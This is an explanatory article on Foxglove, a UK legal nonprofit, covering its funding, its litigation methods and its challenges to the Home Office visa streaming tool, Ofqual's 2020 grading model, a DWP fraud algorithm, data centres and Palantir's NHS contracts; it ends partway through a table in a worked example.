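# Foxglove: the UK legal nonprofit that challenges Big Tech and government technology

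## What Foxglove is and how it builds a case

Foxglove is a British nonprofit that uses lawsuits, investigations and public campaigns to challenge technology companies, and governments whose use of technology it considers unfair. Cori Crider, Martha Dark and Rosa Curling founded it in London in 2019. It is best known for challenging the algorithms that UK authorities used to sort visa applicants and assign school pupils' grades, for opposing the US data company Palantir's contracts with the National Health Service (NHS), and for supporting lawsuits in Kenya by people who had moderated content for Facebook. It had seven employees in mid-2024.

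### People, legal form and money

Two of the founders came from Reprieve, a human rights charity that represents people facing execution or detention without trial. Crider spent twelve years there and led a team acting for Guantánamo detainees and survivors of drone strikes, according to Foxglove's *Cori Crider*. Dark was Reprieve's head of operations and then chief operating officer of Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, according to Foxglove's *Martha Dark, Director*. Curling, previously a solicitor at the London firm Leigh Day, brought the experience in English public law, which governs what public bodies may do. Foxglove's *Rosa Curling, Director* lists her earlier wins, including cases on arms exports to Saudi Arabia, hospital closures and unaccompanied child refugees.

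Foxglove is a community interest company (CIC), incorporated on 14 June 2019 according to its Companies House entry, *FOXGLOVE LEGAL COMMUNITY INTEREST COMPANY*. A CIC must serve a community purpose, and an "asset lock" stops it from handing its property to private owners. Because Foxglove is not a charity, its directors can draw salaries for running it, which charity trustees ordinarily cannot, but its donors get no charitable tax relief. The register lists "Solicitors" and public relations among Foxglove's lines of business, but *Director of Legal*, a job advert it published in spring 2026, describes the organisation as "a CIC, not a practising law firm". Foxglove develops and directs cases, and outside firms act in court.

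Foxglove's income for the year to June 2024 was £1,286,684, according to its *Report and Accounts* (2025), the newest accounts on its website. They are unaudited, as the law allows for a company this small. Grants from trusts and foundations made up 88% of the income, and individual donations less than 5%. The Ford Foundation gave £201,220, the Sigrid Rausing Trust £150,000 and the Oak Foundation £100,000. Three bodies in George Soros's Open Society network together gave about £269,000, roughly a fifth of the total. No technology company is listed as a funder, though Luminate, which gave £53,265, is the philanthropic organisation of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam. Foundations also funded Foxglove early on. 360Giving's *FOXGLOVE LEGAL COMMUNITY INTEREST COMPANY*, a database of published grants, lists eight awards from four British funders between December 2019 and June 2023,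 worth £526,248 in total.

Foxglove is known for lawsuits, but it spent much more on pay and pensions for staff and directors (about £562,000) than on legal expenses (£69,053, about half the previous year's figure). The grants it passed on to partners rose from £2,995 to £220,850.

Crider stepped down as a director in September 2024 to work on antimonopoly policy, Foxglove announced. (The accounts date her resignation to 31 August, while Companies House has 13 September.) Dark and Curling stayed on as co-executive directors. Alix Dunn, who runs the technology consultancy Computer Says Maybe and had sat on Foxglove's advisory council from the start, joined the board as Foxglove was preparing for Crider's exit (Foxglove, 2024). Foxglove's *Co-Executive Director (parental leave cover)* advertised for someone to fill one of the two executive posts for a year from December 2026.

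### Which harms it works on

Foxglove says in *Who We Are* that it wants technology to benefit "everyone, not just the rich and powerful". It goes to court because it thinks existing justice systems, though flawed, can still hold power to account, but it concedes that litigation does not suit every problem.

The "AI harms" Foxglove works on are those that algorithms, data systems and the companies behind them are causing now. Foxglove's *Areas of Work* lists four fields: discriminatory government algorithms, the size and power of the largest technology companies, the treatment of tech workers, and the use of NHS patient data. Tech workers are included because platforms depend on people such as content moderators, who review posts and videos and remove those that break a platform's rules. A moderator may spend the working day on footage of terrorism and child abuse. Since the spread of generative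 AI, Foxglove has also challenged data centres' use of electricity and water, and Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that publishers blame for taking their readers. Asked about the main risks of AI in the European AI Fund's 2022 *Interview with Martha Dark, Foxglove*, Dark named the unfair distribution of its benefits and its abuse by powerful parties.

Much of the wider debate on AI concerns the risk that more advanced systems could escape human control or help someone build a weapon. Foxglove takes no position on those risks in its web pages on its aims, areas of work and results.

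### Finding a claimant and the facts

Foxglove has worked with claimants including a single pupil (over the exam algorithm), a migrants' charity (the visa algorithm), a coalition of disabled people (a benefits algorithm) and the news site openDemocracy (NHS contracts). It has also sued in its own name, with the environmental group Global Action Plan, over a data centre in Buckinghamshire.

Each kind of claimant has its own weakness. An individual whom the decision plainly affects can show the court a concrete injury, gives the press a person to write about, and may qualify for legal aid if poor enough. But a ministry can often settle that person's problem, for example by granting the visa, and keep using the system. An organisation is harder to satisfy that way and can collect evidence from many people, but it must show that it has a real stake in the matter, and its funds are at risk. When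 Foxglove itself sues, it controls the case and bears the risk.

Foxglove often finds it harder to get facts than clients. Dark told the European AI Fund that the Home Office had used its visa algorithm since 2015 and that nobody outside the department knew of it until 2019. Many of Foxglove's early cases began as attempts to get information. The legal charity Public Law Project has since made that first step easier with an open register of known government algorithms, which its *What we do* describes.

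Foxglove usually uses a freedom of information request, a legal demand that a public body release records it holds. The body normally has 20 working days to answer. It can refuse on grounds such as commercial confidentiality or the prevention of crime, and an appeal to the Information Commissioner and then a tribunal can take many months. The deadline for a court case may pass in the meantime, but a claim filed sooner on thin evidence may fail at the first stage. A public body facing judicial review owes the court a "duty of candour", an obligation to disclose the relevant facts even where they hurt its own case, so starting a case can reveal information that a request did not.

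Freedom of information law does not cover private companies, so in cases against these companies Foxglove depends heavily on workers and whistleblowers, many of whom have signed confidentiality agreements. Dark said Facebook's moderators worked under terms meant to stop them from discussing the job even with their families.

### The pre-action letter

Before filing a claim, the claimant's lawyers normally send the other side a pre-action letter setting out the claim and inviting them to settle. In judicial review, the lawyers use the letter to identify the decision they are challenging, explain why they consider it unlawful, state what the claimant wants and request documents. The public body usually gets 14 days to reply.

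The letter costs little and often produces the first detailed official account of how a system works. It also alerts the opponent, who may use the fortnight before replying to fix its paperwork, for instance by carrying out an equality assessment that it should have done earlier. The time limit for bringing a claim keeps running meanwhile, so in urgent cases the lawyers can shorten the reply period or go straight to court.

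Foxglove has to judge how much to demand. A ministry can release documents or carry out a proper assessment without embarrassment, but it may then keep using the algorithm. Demanding that it withdraw the algorithm addresses the harm directly, but gives officials more reason to fight.

### Judicial review

Judicial review is a court case in which a judge decides whether a public body acted lawfully. If a minister uses an algorithm, for example, the judge decides whether the minister had the power to use it and used that power properly, not whether the algorithm is good policy. The description below applies to England and Wales.

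The claimant needs a "sufficient interest" in the matter. Courts interpret this broadly enough to include campaign groups with a serious record on the subject, so charities can sue where no affected individual wants to. The claimant must file promptly, and no later than three months after the event being challenged, or six weeks for planning decisions. A judge then reads the papers and allows only arguable claims to go to a full hearing.

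The traditional grounds for judicial review are that the body misread or exceeded its legal powers, that it followed an unfair procedure, or that no reasonable authority could have reached the decision. Claimants can also argue breaches of human rights law, data protection law and the duty on public bodies to consider equality. In February 2026, for example, in a case that did not involve Foxglove, the High Court held that the Home Secretary's ban on the protest group Palestine Action should be quashed. Metzer (2026), in *Divisional Court quashes Palestine Action proscription*, gives the court's two reasons: the minister had not followed the relevant policy guidance and had not struck a fair balance with the rights the ban affected. The Home Secretary said she would appeal.

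A claimant who wins may get less than the public expects. The court can quash a decision, forbid a planned one, order the public body to perform a duty or declare what the law is. It seldom awards damages. The decision usually goes back to the same body, which may reach the same result again, this time lawfully. The court can also refuse a remedy if the outcome would very likely have been much the same without the error.

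The loser normally pays the winner's legal costs as well as its own. A judge can cap that liability in public interest cases, but only once the claim has permission to proceed, so the claimant risks an uncapped bill until then. Environmental claims have their own caps. An uncapped bill of £100,000 would use up about a third of the £304,628 Foxglove held in reserves in June 2024. Foxglove covers some of its costs by crowdfunding. For the data-centre case, it reached its target on the website CrowdJustice and then asked for more to help cover staff time.

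### Companies, regulators and courts abroad

Judicial review does not generally apply to private companies. A claim against Meta or Amazon in a British court is an ordinary civil or employment case, which is harder for campaigners to bring. *Empowering people to hold tech accountable*, a November 2026 paper by Swee Leng Harris for the think tank IPPR, attributes much of the difficulty to civil procedure. An NGO generally lacks standing, so it must find people whose own rights the company breached and who are willing to sue. There is no general "opt-out" collective action, in which one claim covers everyone in a group unless they leave it. Harris wants it for claims against tech companies, including workers' rights cases. Cost caps like those in judicial review are not available for public interest claims against companies. A 2023 Supreme Court decision also made many agreements with commercial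 litigation funders unenforceable.

Harris recommends legislation on each point and thinks some of it could come quickly, such as secondary legislation giving NGOs standing under data protection law. Opponents of opt-out claims object that funders and lawyers can drive cases that few group members asked for and take much of the proceeds. Harris partly answers this objection by also calling for regulation of funders. Harris's diagnosis fits Foxglove's practice, since its British cases against Amazon and TikTok have workers as claimants.

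A complaint to a regulator avoids most of these obstacles. In June 2025 Foxglove and its partners complained to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that publishers could keep their work out of Google's AI Overviews only by leaving Google Search. A year later the CMA announced rules to give publishers an opt-out, which Foxglove's *Our impact and success* counts as a win. The complaint surely helped bring the issue to officials' attention, but the CMA had opened its own investigation of Google's search business five months earlier, so it is hard to tell how much difference the complaint made. Complainants also cannot control the timetable, and Foxglove is still pressing the CMA to move faster.

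The remaining option is to sue abroad, where Foxglove backs local lawyers. In Kenya it has worked with the advocate Mercy Mutemi on the moderators' cases, and in September 2026 it announced an appeal with housing campaigners against a data centre in Cape Town. Local lawyers know the law and have the right to appear in court, and the workers and witnesses are close by. A foreign constitution or labour statute may also offer more than English law does. But a multinational can contest the court's jurisdiction (its power to hear the case), and that dispute can take years before anyone argues about the facts.

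### Publicity, and what a concession is worth

Foxglove times its campaigns around its cases. *Digital Campaigner*, a Foxglove job advert from August 2026, includes among the duties mobilising supporters "at critical points in Foxglove's cases" with petitions and emails. During the exam dispute, a petition gathered hundreds of thousands of signatures while the lawyers prepared their claim. Publicity makes a system politically harder to defend, and it brings in donations and sometimes witnesses. Quiet negotiation lets officials back down without a headline and keeps nervous clients out of the papers. Foxglove mostly chooses publicity, which fits its view that court victories alone do not produce lasting change. When a minister backs down, outsiders therefore struggle to separate the effect of the legal argument from that of the public anger.

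Much of Foxglove's record consists of concessions, in which ministers backed down before the court ruled. This is usually the best available result for a client because it comes sooner than a ruling, removes the chance of losing and leaves nothing to appeal. A claimant who has obtained what it sued for can also normally ask the other side to pay its legal costs. Claimants have little choice about accepting a concession, because judges are reluctant to rule on a dispute that has become academic once a ministry has withdrawn its decision, though they can make exceptions in the public interest.

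When a case ends in a concession, the client gives up a reasoned judgment. A High Court ruling that a type of algorithm is unlawful would bind lower courts, and other High Court judges would usually follow it. Without such a ruling, another department can go on using a similar tool, and the department that conceded can build a replacement and defend it in a new case.

The Buckinghamshire data centre case shows how easily the two are confused. The developer had avoided a full environmental impact assessment by promising measures to limit the damage, but nothing legally bound it to carry them out. The government conceded days before the hearing, calling this "a serious logical error", and the developer conceded some months later. The case set no legal precedent because it ended without a contested ruling, although Foxglove writes that the outcome "established a precedent" for every new data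 centre. Planning officials may well be more careful after the government's admission, and objectors elsewhere can quote it in their own pre-action letters, but a developer who disagrees can still argue the point in court.

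## Getting government algorithms withdrawn: visas, exam grades and benefits

In August 2020, the British government dropped two algorithms within two weeks while Foxglove was backing legal challenges to them. The Home Office stopped using a tool that sorted visa applications, and ministers abandoned a statistical model that had set grades for A-levels, the exams that decide most university places in England. No court ruled on either algorithm. A later challenge to a benefits algorithm led to some disclosure but ended in 2025 without the algorithm being withdrawn.

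### How the visa tool sorted people

The Home Office began rolling out its "streaming tool" in 2015. Clerks entered an application, the tool ran through yes/no questions about the applicant and produced a colour rating, and an officer then decided whether to grant the visa. The official inspector of borders and immigration described the process in 2017 in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*. The figures below are for visit visas handled in Croydon, and the approval rates cover January and February 2017.

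| Rating | Meaning | Decisions expected per officer per day | Visas granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Low risk, often with evidence of past compliance | 75 | 96.36% |
| Amber | Medium risk, with limited or mixed evidence | 35 | 81.08% |
| Red | High risk, with refusal more likely | 25 | 48.59% |

The Home Office kept a list of "suspect" nationalities and automatically gave applicants with those nationalities a red rating, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). For other applicants, nationality could still contribute to an amber or red rating. The Home Office could add a country to the list if its nationals had many "adverse events", such as overstaying a visa, working without permission or having a visa application refused.

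That last rule created a feedback loop. If officers refused many applicants from a country, partly because the tool had marked them red, the refusals raised its count of adverse events and helped keep it on the list. The next applicants from that country started with a red rating, even if fewer of their compatriots were breaking the rules.

A tool that accurately picked out weak applications would also produce a gap between green and red approvals, so the gap does not prove bias by itself. But the inspectors warned of "confirmation bias", in which officers overlook evidence that contradicts the rating. When the inspectors disputed some decisions, managers seemed to justify them by the colour. A later inspection, quoted by the immigration law service EIN, found that officers did not refuse red cases automatically. Its inspectors had more doubts about the green cases, which Croydon was approving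 almost without exception.

### The discrimination claim and the Home Office's answer

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, brought the case with Foxglove's support. Rosa Curling, then at Leigh Day, was one of the solicitors. According to the Digital Freedom Fund (2020), JCWI and Foxglove first spent a long time extracting information about the tool. The fund paid for the pre-action letter with an emergency grant and later funded the rest of the case. The two organisations filed for judicial review in June 2020.

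JCWI argued that the tool discriminated directly on grounds of race, which in the Equality Act 2010 includes nationality. But the Act lets a minister authorise officials to examine applications from certain nationalities more rigorously, and the Home Office had such an authorisation. The dispute depended on what the ratings did in practice. If officers used them only to decide which applications to examine more closely, the authorisation arguably covered them. Foxglove and JCWI said that the ratings also influenced who got a visa, which the minister had not authorised. They added that the feedback loop made the system irrational, and that the Home Office had not carried out the data protection assessment the law required.

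In support, Foxglove said the 2017 inspection had found that the tool had become a "de facto decision-making tool". A later chief inspector, Neal (2023), describes the same passage in *An inspection of visit visa operations* as a concern that the tool might become one. The difference mattered to the claim, and a judge would probably have had to look at individual decisions to resolve it.

The Home Office gave way before any hearing. On 3 August 2020, its lawyers wrote that it would suspend the tool from 7 August "pending a redesign". *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge* (Trendall, 2020) quotes their letter, in which they said the Home Secretary did not accept the allegations but would consider the points about unconscious bias and nationality. They added that the department had already stopped using the tool for many types of visa, and that low volumes during the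 pandemic made it a good time to redesign the system. The Home Secretary also promised to carry out and disclose equality and data protection assessments for any new system, according to *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (Monckton Chambers, 2020), published by the claimants' barristers.

JCWI said the decision "effectively concedes the claim", which was true of the tool's use. But the claimants had also wanted the court to declare the tool unlawful, and it never did. Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* nonetheless calls the case "the first successful judicial review" of such a system. The pandemic was more than an excuse, since senior managers still gave it as a reason when they spoke to Neal's inspectors more than two years later. But they also acknowledged that the lawsuit had made them reconsider their approach,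 which is better evidence of its effect than either side's press statements.

### Nationality comes back

Staff at first sorted applications by hand, using four conditions that covered recent travel, employment, length of stay and the cost of the trip relative to income. Applicants who met at least three went to a junior officer, and the rest to a more senior one. Nationality played no part until October 2021, when the Home Office brought back a nationality list under a ministerial authorisation. The following month it partly automated the process again.

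When Neal's team inspected the new system, it had 42 "risk profiles", 41 of which sent applications to the more senior officers. The profiles combined nationality with other characteristics. All had an equality assessment, although ten assessments were overdue for review. Neal concluded that the system appeared to comply with equality law, and one Home Office manager called it "legally bulletproof". The inspectors were less impressed by one profile, which covered a large share of one country's applicants on the grounds that about 6% of the people matching it had claimed asylum after getting a visa.

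A weaker version of the feedback loop may also have survived. The criteria for the new list include asylum claims and refusals under two immigration rules on deception, so some refusals can still help keep a country on it. Home Office guidance from May 2023, *Complexity application routing solution (visits)*, confirms that routing "includes nationality-based differentiation". It also tells officers not to base their decisions on the routing, and junior officers can grant visas but not refuse them. In *Visas*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Malhotra (2024) says that neither the old tool nor the new one used AI. That is plausible for a set of yes/no questions, but a simple rule can create a feedback loop as easily as a complex model can.

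The case removed nationality from the sorting of visit visas for a little over a year, and the system that followed was narrower and better documented, but the case did not stop the Home Office from treating some nationalities with more suspicion.

### How Ofqual's model set A-level grades

Covid-19 closed schools in 2020 and the government cancelled exams. Ofqual, England's exams regulator, asked each school for a predicted grade for every pupil in every subject, and for a ranking of the pupils from strongest to weakest. The predictions were generous. They would have given an A or A* to about 38% of entries, compared with about 25% the year before. Ofqual wanted results in line with earlier years, so it used a model that worked roughly as follows:

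1. For each subject, it took the school's results over the previous three years and calculated the share of pupils who had got each grade. Call this share C.
2. It adjusted C for the ability of the new class. From pupils' earlier exam results, it estimated the share who would get that grade in the new class (q) and in the earlier classes (p). The adjusted share was C + r(q − p), where r was the proportion of pupils whose earlier results Ofqual could match.
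3. It gave out the grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. If the adjusted share of A* grades was 10% in a class of 20, the top two pupils got an A*.
4. It then set grade boundaries so that national results stayed close to those of earlier years.

In a large class, the teachers' predicted grades therefore had no direct effect, and only their ranking of pupils counted. An outstanding pupil at a school with a weak record could miss the top grade because nobody there had earned it before.

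Ofqual made an exception for small classes, because a few past results are a poor guide to the next ones. It kept the teachers' grades for classes of fewer than about five pupils, blended them with the model's results for classes of five to 15, and used the model alone for larger classes. This made statistical sense but favoured private schools, which more often teach small classes. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at independent schools and by 2 points at comprehensives. Sixth-form colleges and state schools with larger cohorts did particularly badly, according to Cornerstone Barristers' *U-turn on A-level algorithm in wake of JR threats*.

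Results came out on 13 August. The model had put 39.1% of grades below teachers' predictions, FE Week reported. Most of these were one grade lower, and about 3.5% of all grades were lower by two or more.

### The student's claim and the other pressures

Foxglove supported Curtis Parfitt-Ford, an 18-year-old from a west London comprehensive. It sent Ofqual a first legal letter the day before the results, under the slogan "Grade the student, not the school", which Statewatch (2020) reproduces. The formal pre-action letter followed on 14 August and argued that Ofqual had exceeded its statutory powers, breached data protection law, discriminated unlawfully and made procedural errors. The data protection argument was partly about profiling, according to ITPro's *UK gov's "unfair" A-Level algorithm faces several legal challenges*. European rules then in force in Britain restricted the use of computers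 to make important decisions about people without real human involvement. Ofqual could have replied that teachers had ranked every pupil, so that argument was far from certain to succeed.

On 17 August the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, announced that pupils would get their teachers' grades after all. Cornerstone Barristers, whose member Estelle Dehon acted for Parfitt-Ford, said his lawyers were less than a day from filing a claim. Foxglove later wrote that it had "launched legal proceedings", but the dispute ended before a claim was filed.

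Ministers also faced pressure from many other sources. Scotland had scrapped its downgrades on 11 August, and pupils were protesting in London and elsewhere. Parfitt-Ford's petition had passed 135,000 signatures by the day after the results and later reached about 250,000. The equality regulator warned that it might intervene, and the campaign group Good Law Project was preparing a separate claim. Schools Week reported that Ofqual published guidance on appeals and withdrew it within hours. Results for 16-year-olds were due that week, and most of them would also depend on an algorithm.

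Scotland changed course without Foxglove's claim, so public anger might well have been enough in England too. The legal threat probably affected the timing, because ministers would otherwise have had to defend the model in court just as a second set of results came out. Foxglove attributes the change to "extreme pressure" in general.

### The benefits algorithm

In December 2021 Foxglove and the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People began challenging the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state benefits. They suspected that an algorithm was singling out disabled people for fraud investigations. According to Foxglove's *secret algorithm targets disabled people unfairly for benefit probes* (2021), disabled people described living in "fear of the brown envelope" that might tell them they were under investigation.

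The coalition first wrote to ask how the system worked. It considered the reply inadequate and in February 2022 sent a letter before action about a system called the General Matching Service, as Local Government Lawyer's *DWP faces legal action over use of algorithm* reported. On 2 May 2025 the coalition told its donors that the case was over, in its *Help us fight the DWP’s secret benefits algorithm*.

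The main disclosures were limited. According to Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, the algorithm gives each claimant a "risk score", and staff review the cases it refers to them. The coalition's update describes a tool for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, but does not make clear how that tool relates to the General Matching Service named in 2022. No court found discrimination, and the DWP did not withdraw the algorithm.

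The visa case had been easier to build than the benefits case because the Home Office had confirmed in writing that it used nationality, and official inspectors had published approval rates for each colour rating. An algorithm can disadvantage disabled people without any question about disability, for example by treating unusual spending or frequent changes of circumstances as suspicious. To prove that the DWP's system did this, the coalition needed to know how often it flagged disabled people compared with others, and only the department could produce those figures. Error rates for different groups would be of very little use to fraudsters, though the department has a legitimate reason to keep secret some other details that could help them avoid detection.

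Complaining to the Information Commissioner has sometimes helped people obtain DWP documents that others who asked for the same information did not get. *Automated Discrimination*, a report for Open Rights Group (Chiusi, 2026), found that officials also refuse requests about AI in the immigration system, routinely citing national security.

### Data centres in Buckinghamshire and Cape Town

Foxglove has since used public law to challenge planning decisions for large data centres, where the missing information is about electricity and water. It brought a case with Global Action Plan over a 90-megawatt centre on a former landfill site at Iver, Buckinghamshire. The local council had refused permission, but Angela Rayner, then deputy prime minister, overruled it in July 2025. The two groups argued that she had ignored the centre's demand for power and water and had not properly considered its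 effect on the climate, according to Leigh Day's *Legal challenge launched over government approval of Buckinghamshire hyperscale data centre* (2025).

Global Action Plan reported that in January 2026 the government conceded only that it had failed to hold the developer, Greystoke, to its promises on climate. Greystoke continued to defend the case, so the High Court allowed the claim to proceed. In April Greystoke accepted that binding environmental conditions must apply, according to Foxglove's *Government concedes Woodlands data centre case* (2026), but it still sought to build. The law firm Gowling WLG called the government's move "a procedural capitulation, not a policy U‑turn", which seems right, since ministers can approve a scheme again once they secure the conditions.

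In Cape Town, Foxglove and the Housing Assembly, a local social movement, are challenging the rezoning of land at an industrial park for one or two data centres. A city tribunal approved the rezoning on 14 July 2026. The groups lodged their appeal on 6 August and announced it in September. They say nearby communities had no proper consultation and the application lacked information on water, electricity, emissions and noise (Broughton, 2026, *Activists Appeal Cape Town Data Centre Approval*).

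*Foxglove and housing campaigners appeal against Cape Town hyperscale data centre* (Hegarty, 2026) attributes the application to the US company Equinix. According to Bizcommunity's *Equinix faces challenge to Cape Town data centres over environmental concerns*, Equinix says that it has bought the land but has not submitted a planning application, and that it will provide details if it decides to build. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing, because the objectors want the city to have those details before it agrees to the land's new use.

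*Data Centre Deal* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that the appeal has suspended the approval and that the city is drafting guidelines for large data centres. Broughton (2026) reported in *Appeal Against Cape Town Data Centre Heard Behind Closed Doors* that an advisory panel heard the appeal on 2 December and excluded the media. The mayor has 90 days to decide after the panel makes its recommendation.

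## Contesting Palantir's contracts with the NHS

Palantir began working for the NHS in March 2020, reportedly for £1. By the end of 2023 it had won a contract worth up to £330 million. The company sells software that combines and analyses large sets of data, and has worked for the CIA and US immigration enforcement. Foxglove first tried to find out what the NHS contracts said, then tried to make ministers consult patients about them. By 2026 it was trying to get Palantir removed from the NHS. In November 2026 the government announced that the current contract would end in 2029, two years later than Foxglove wanted.

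### The Covid-19 datastore

On 28 March 2020 the government announced a Covid-19 "datastore", a pool of health information to help officials follow the epidemic and decide where to send resources. The government named the technology companies involved but did not publish their contracts. Foxglove requested them under freedom of information law on 3 April. According to the timeline in Foxglove's *BREAKTHROUGH*, officials said on 14 May that they were still weighing the public interest against the companies' commercial interests. Foxglove and openDemocracy threatened to sue, and the government released the contracts on 5 June, hours before openDemocracy was due to file a claim.

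The original terms gave companies including Palantir intellectual property rights in what they created and allowed them to train their models on the work, according to openDemocracy's *Under pressure, UK government releases NHS COVID data deals with big tech*. Government lawyers said a later amendment had solved this problem in the contract with Faculty, a British AI company earning more than £1 million from the project. The amendment came after Foxglove's first request, which may well have prompted it, but the government did not release the amended contract when it released the others.

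### What the government conceded over the £23 million deal

In December 2020 Palantir got a two-year, £23 million contract. It covered work well beyond the pandemic, including Brexit and NHS workforce plans, according to the BBC's *Palantir*. A rival supplier told the BBC that companies often underbid for a first contract because "once you're in, you're in".

openDemocracy sued in February 2021 with Foxglove's support. It argued that NHS England should have carried out a data protection impact assessment before awarding the contract, as Dyer (2021), in *Government faces legal action over £23m deal involving patient data*, reported. Such an assessment examines the risks of using personal data and can involve consulting the public. The NHS replied that it had completed one in April 2020 and would do another if Palantir's role grew.

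openDemocracy withdrew the case at the end of March, after the government had made three commitments:

- It would not extend Palantir's work on the datastore beyond Covid without involving the public. Foxglove's *Success! UK government concedes lawsuit over £23m NHS ‘data deal’* says it promised to consult people, while Byline Times' *Government Admits Defeat Over £23 Million NHS Data Contract* (2021) says only that it promised to notify them.
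- Before any such extension, it would check again whether the work complied with data protection law.
- It would ask the public, partly through patient juries, whether a company like Palantir was suitable for a long-term role in the NHS.

The £23 million contract stayed in force, and the government still refused to disclose which NHS databases Palantir could use. openDemocracy announced the outcome under the headline *We’ve won our lawsuit over Matt Hancock’s £23m NHS data deal*. An NHS spokesperson said openDemocracy had dropped the case because it "hadn't a leg to stand on", and that the NHS would have followed the proper process anyway. IT Pro corrected its article *Gov 'forced into major U-turn' on NHS deal with Palantir*, which had originally said that openDemocracy won.

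Both sides exaggerated. openDemocracy won no ruling, and the NHS's promise to assess data protection risks added little to what the law already required. But its promise of patient juries went beyond those requirements, and the NHS had little reason to make it if the legal claim was as hopeless as its spokesperson said. None of the commitments prevented Palantir from competing for a larger contract.

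### The collection of GP records

That summer Foxglove also fought a plan that did not depend on Palantir. NHS Digital, which then ran much of the health service's IT, intended to copy the records of every GP patient in England into a central database for planning and research, including commercial research. It would disguise patients' identities, but in a way that someone could reverse. Patients had until 23 June 2021 to opt out. After that, they could stop new data from being added but could not remove what was already there.

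On 3 June five organisations and the Conservative MP David Davis sent a pre-action letter arguing that the plan was unlawful without patients' consent. They were ready to seek an emergency injunction. Five days later the government postponed the deadline. By August it had abolished the deadline and agreed that patients could opt out fully at any time. It then put the scheme on hold. *Stop the plans to centralise NHS health data without consent* (Dark, 2021) describes these steps in updates to the campaign's donors.

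This result was more substantial than the one in the £23 million case because the government changed the scheme itself. The legal threat was only one of the causes. Dark also credits petitions and a public outcry, and says that millions of people opted out within a month. NHS Digital already seemed to favour a pause days after the letter arrived, while the health department was still resisting.

### What the Federated Data Platform does

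Hospitals keep information in many systems that do not work well together. To schedule an operation, for example, staff may have to check one system for what the patient needs and another for a free operating theatre. The Federated Data Platform (FDP) connects to these systems and shows their data together. Trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals, can use it to schedule surgery, manage waiting lists and discharge patients sooner.

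*What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026), a briefing for MPs, explains that each trust has its own version of the platform and is the "data controller", the body legally responsible for deciding how the data is used. NHS England runs a separate national version, and local organisations remove names and NHS numbers before sharing data with it. Foxglove calls the platform the largest centralisation of health data in NHS history. That is misleading if it suggests one database holding everyone's records, but a shared platform does make it easier to combine data later.

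NHS England awarded the contract in November 2023 to a group of companies led by Palantir. The contract began in March 2024 and committed the NHS for three years, with options to extend it to seven. Declining to extend it in March 2027 became known as using the "break clause".

### The challenge to its legal basis

The Doctors' Association UK, the patient group Just Treatment and the National Pensioners Convention had been questioning the plans since December 2022. A week after the award, they sent a pre-action letter with Foxglove's support. They argued that existing law did not allow the government to move patient data into the platform, so ministers had to return to Parliament and consult the public (Foxglove's *Legal action launched*). The NHS denied this, according to IAPP's *NHS England sued over new health data platform* (2023).

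In June 2026 Dark told donors that the case was over "for now" and offered refunds, but mentioned no court ruling. Parliament had passed the Data (Use and Access) Act in 2025, which Dark said was meant to provide the missing legal basis. If so, ministers thought the legal basis was worth strengthening, though they may have considered the doubts about it unfounded. In practice the campaigners had lost their main legal argument and turned to persuading ministers to end the contract.

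### The case for the platform, and the objections

NHS England and Palantir have a reasonable case that does not depend on disputed figures. Scattered records waste staff time, and previous attempts to join them up have failed. The health minister Ahmed (2026) told Parliament in a written answer that any supplier could bid for the contract and that several assessors judged the bids against set criteria. In an earlier answer, Ahmed (2025) said that trusts were adopting the platform faster than planned. By November 2026, NHS England counted 142 trusts as live on it. NHS England and Palantir also say the contract has safeguards against dependence on the supplier.

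One main objection is that patients may not trust Palantir. Critics cite its military and immigration work and its co-founder Peter Thiel, who called British affection for the NHS "Stockholm Syndrome". In a 2023 YouGov poll cited by Foxglove, 48% of adults in England who had not opted out of sharing their health data said they were likely to opt out if a private company ran the FDP. Dark calculated that this would mean more than 20 million people.

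The actual numbers have been far smaller. The health minister James Frith told MPs that mistrust of Palantir was driving opt-outs, with about 60,000 more in four months (Stanciuc (2026), in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*). These opt-outs could do harm by withholding data from medical research, but they may not affect Palantir much. An NHS official told the BBC in 2023 that patients could not opt out of the FDP itself.

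NHS England also damaged trust by giving the National Data Guardian, the official adviser on confidential health data, incorrect information about who could access data in the FDP. A minister apologised in June 2026, calling the mistake a documentation error that had not weakened the safeguards, according to Digital Health's *Health minister apologises for NHSE error on FDP data access* (2026).

The other main objection is that the NHS may become unable to leave, because Palantir's software costs more to replace as hospitals build more tools and routines on it. In a 2026 motion, 33 MPs objected that key components remain under the supplier's control and that the NHS is paying for a subscription to something it does not own (UK Parliament's *Palantir and the NHS (No. 2)* (2026)). In June 2026 the cross-party Science, Innovation and Technology Committee urged the government to use the break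 clause and either build a replacement or find a British supplier. It called Palantir's growing role in the public sector an "unacceptable point of weakness" (*MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026)).

The argument about dependence would apply to any dominant supplier, however respectable. Martin Wrigley, the Liberal Democrat MP who opened a debate on the FDP in April 2026, was enthusiastic about better use of NHS data and asked ministers to correct "a series of mistakes" in how they were pursuing it (Hansard, 2026).

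### Did the platform produce 100,000 extra operations?

Ministers and Palantir said that the FDP had helped more than 100,000 additional patients get operations. The figure came from comparing the number of operations at each trust before and after it adopted a scheduling tool, then adding up the differences.

On 2 June 2026 NHS England (2026) answered a freedom of information request for the trust-by-trust figures behind such totals. Adshead (2026) reported on 16 June, in *NHS trusts operating on fewer patients with Palantir FDP, warns Foxglove*, that Foxglove had analysed the data and found that about 30% of the trusts using the scheduling tools were doing fewer operations than before.

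NHS England had already qualified its claims. On 6 June, after the release of the data but before Foxglove published its analysis, it added a sentence to its website saying "We cannot therefore draw conclusions about cause and effect", because it had not controlled for other variables. It told the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics, that it had updated the page partly because of the many information requests it had received.

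A before-and-after comparison shows neither that the tool helped nor that it did harm. Suppose two hospitals each did 1,000 operations in the three months before adopting it:

| Hospital | Before | After | Change | Without the tool | Real effect of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1,100 | +100 | 1,150 | −50 |
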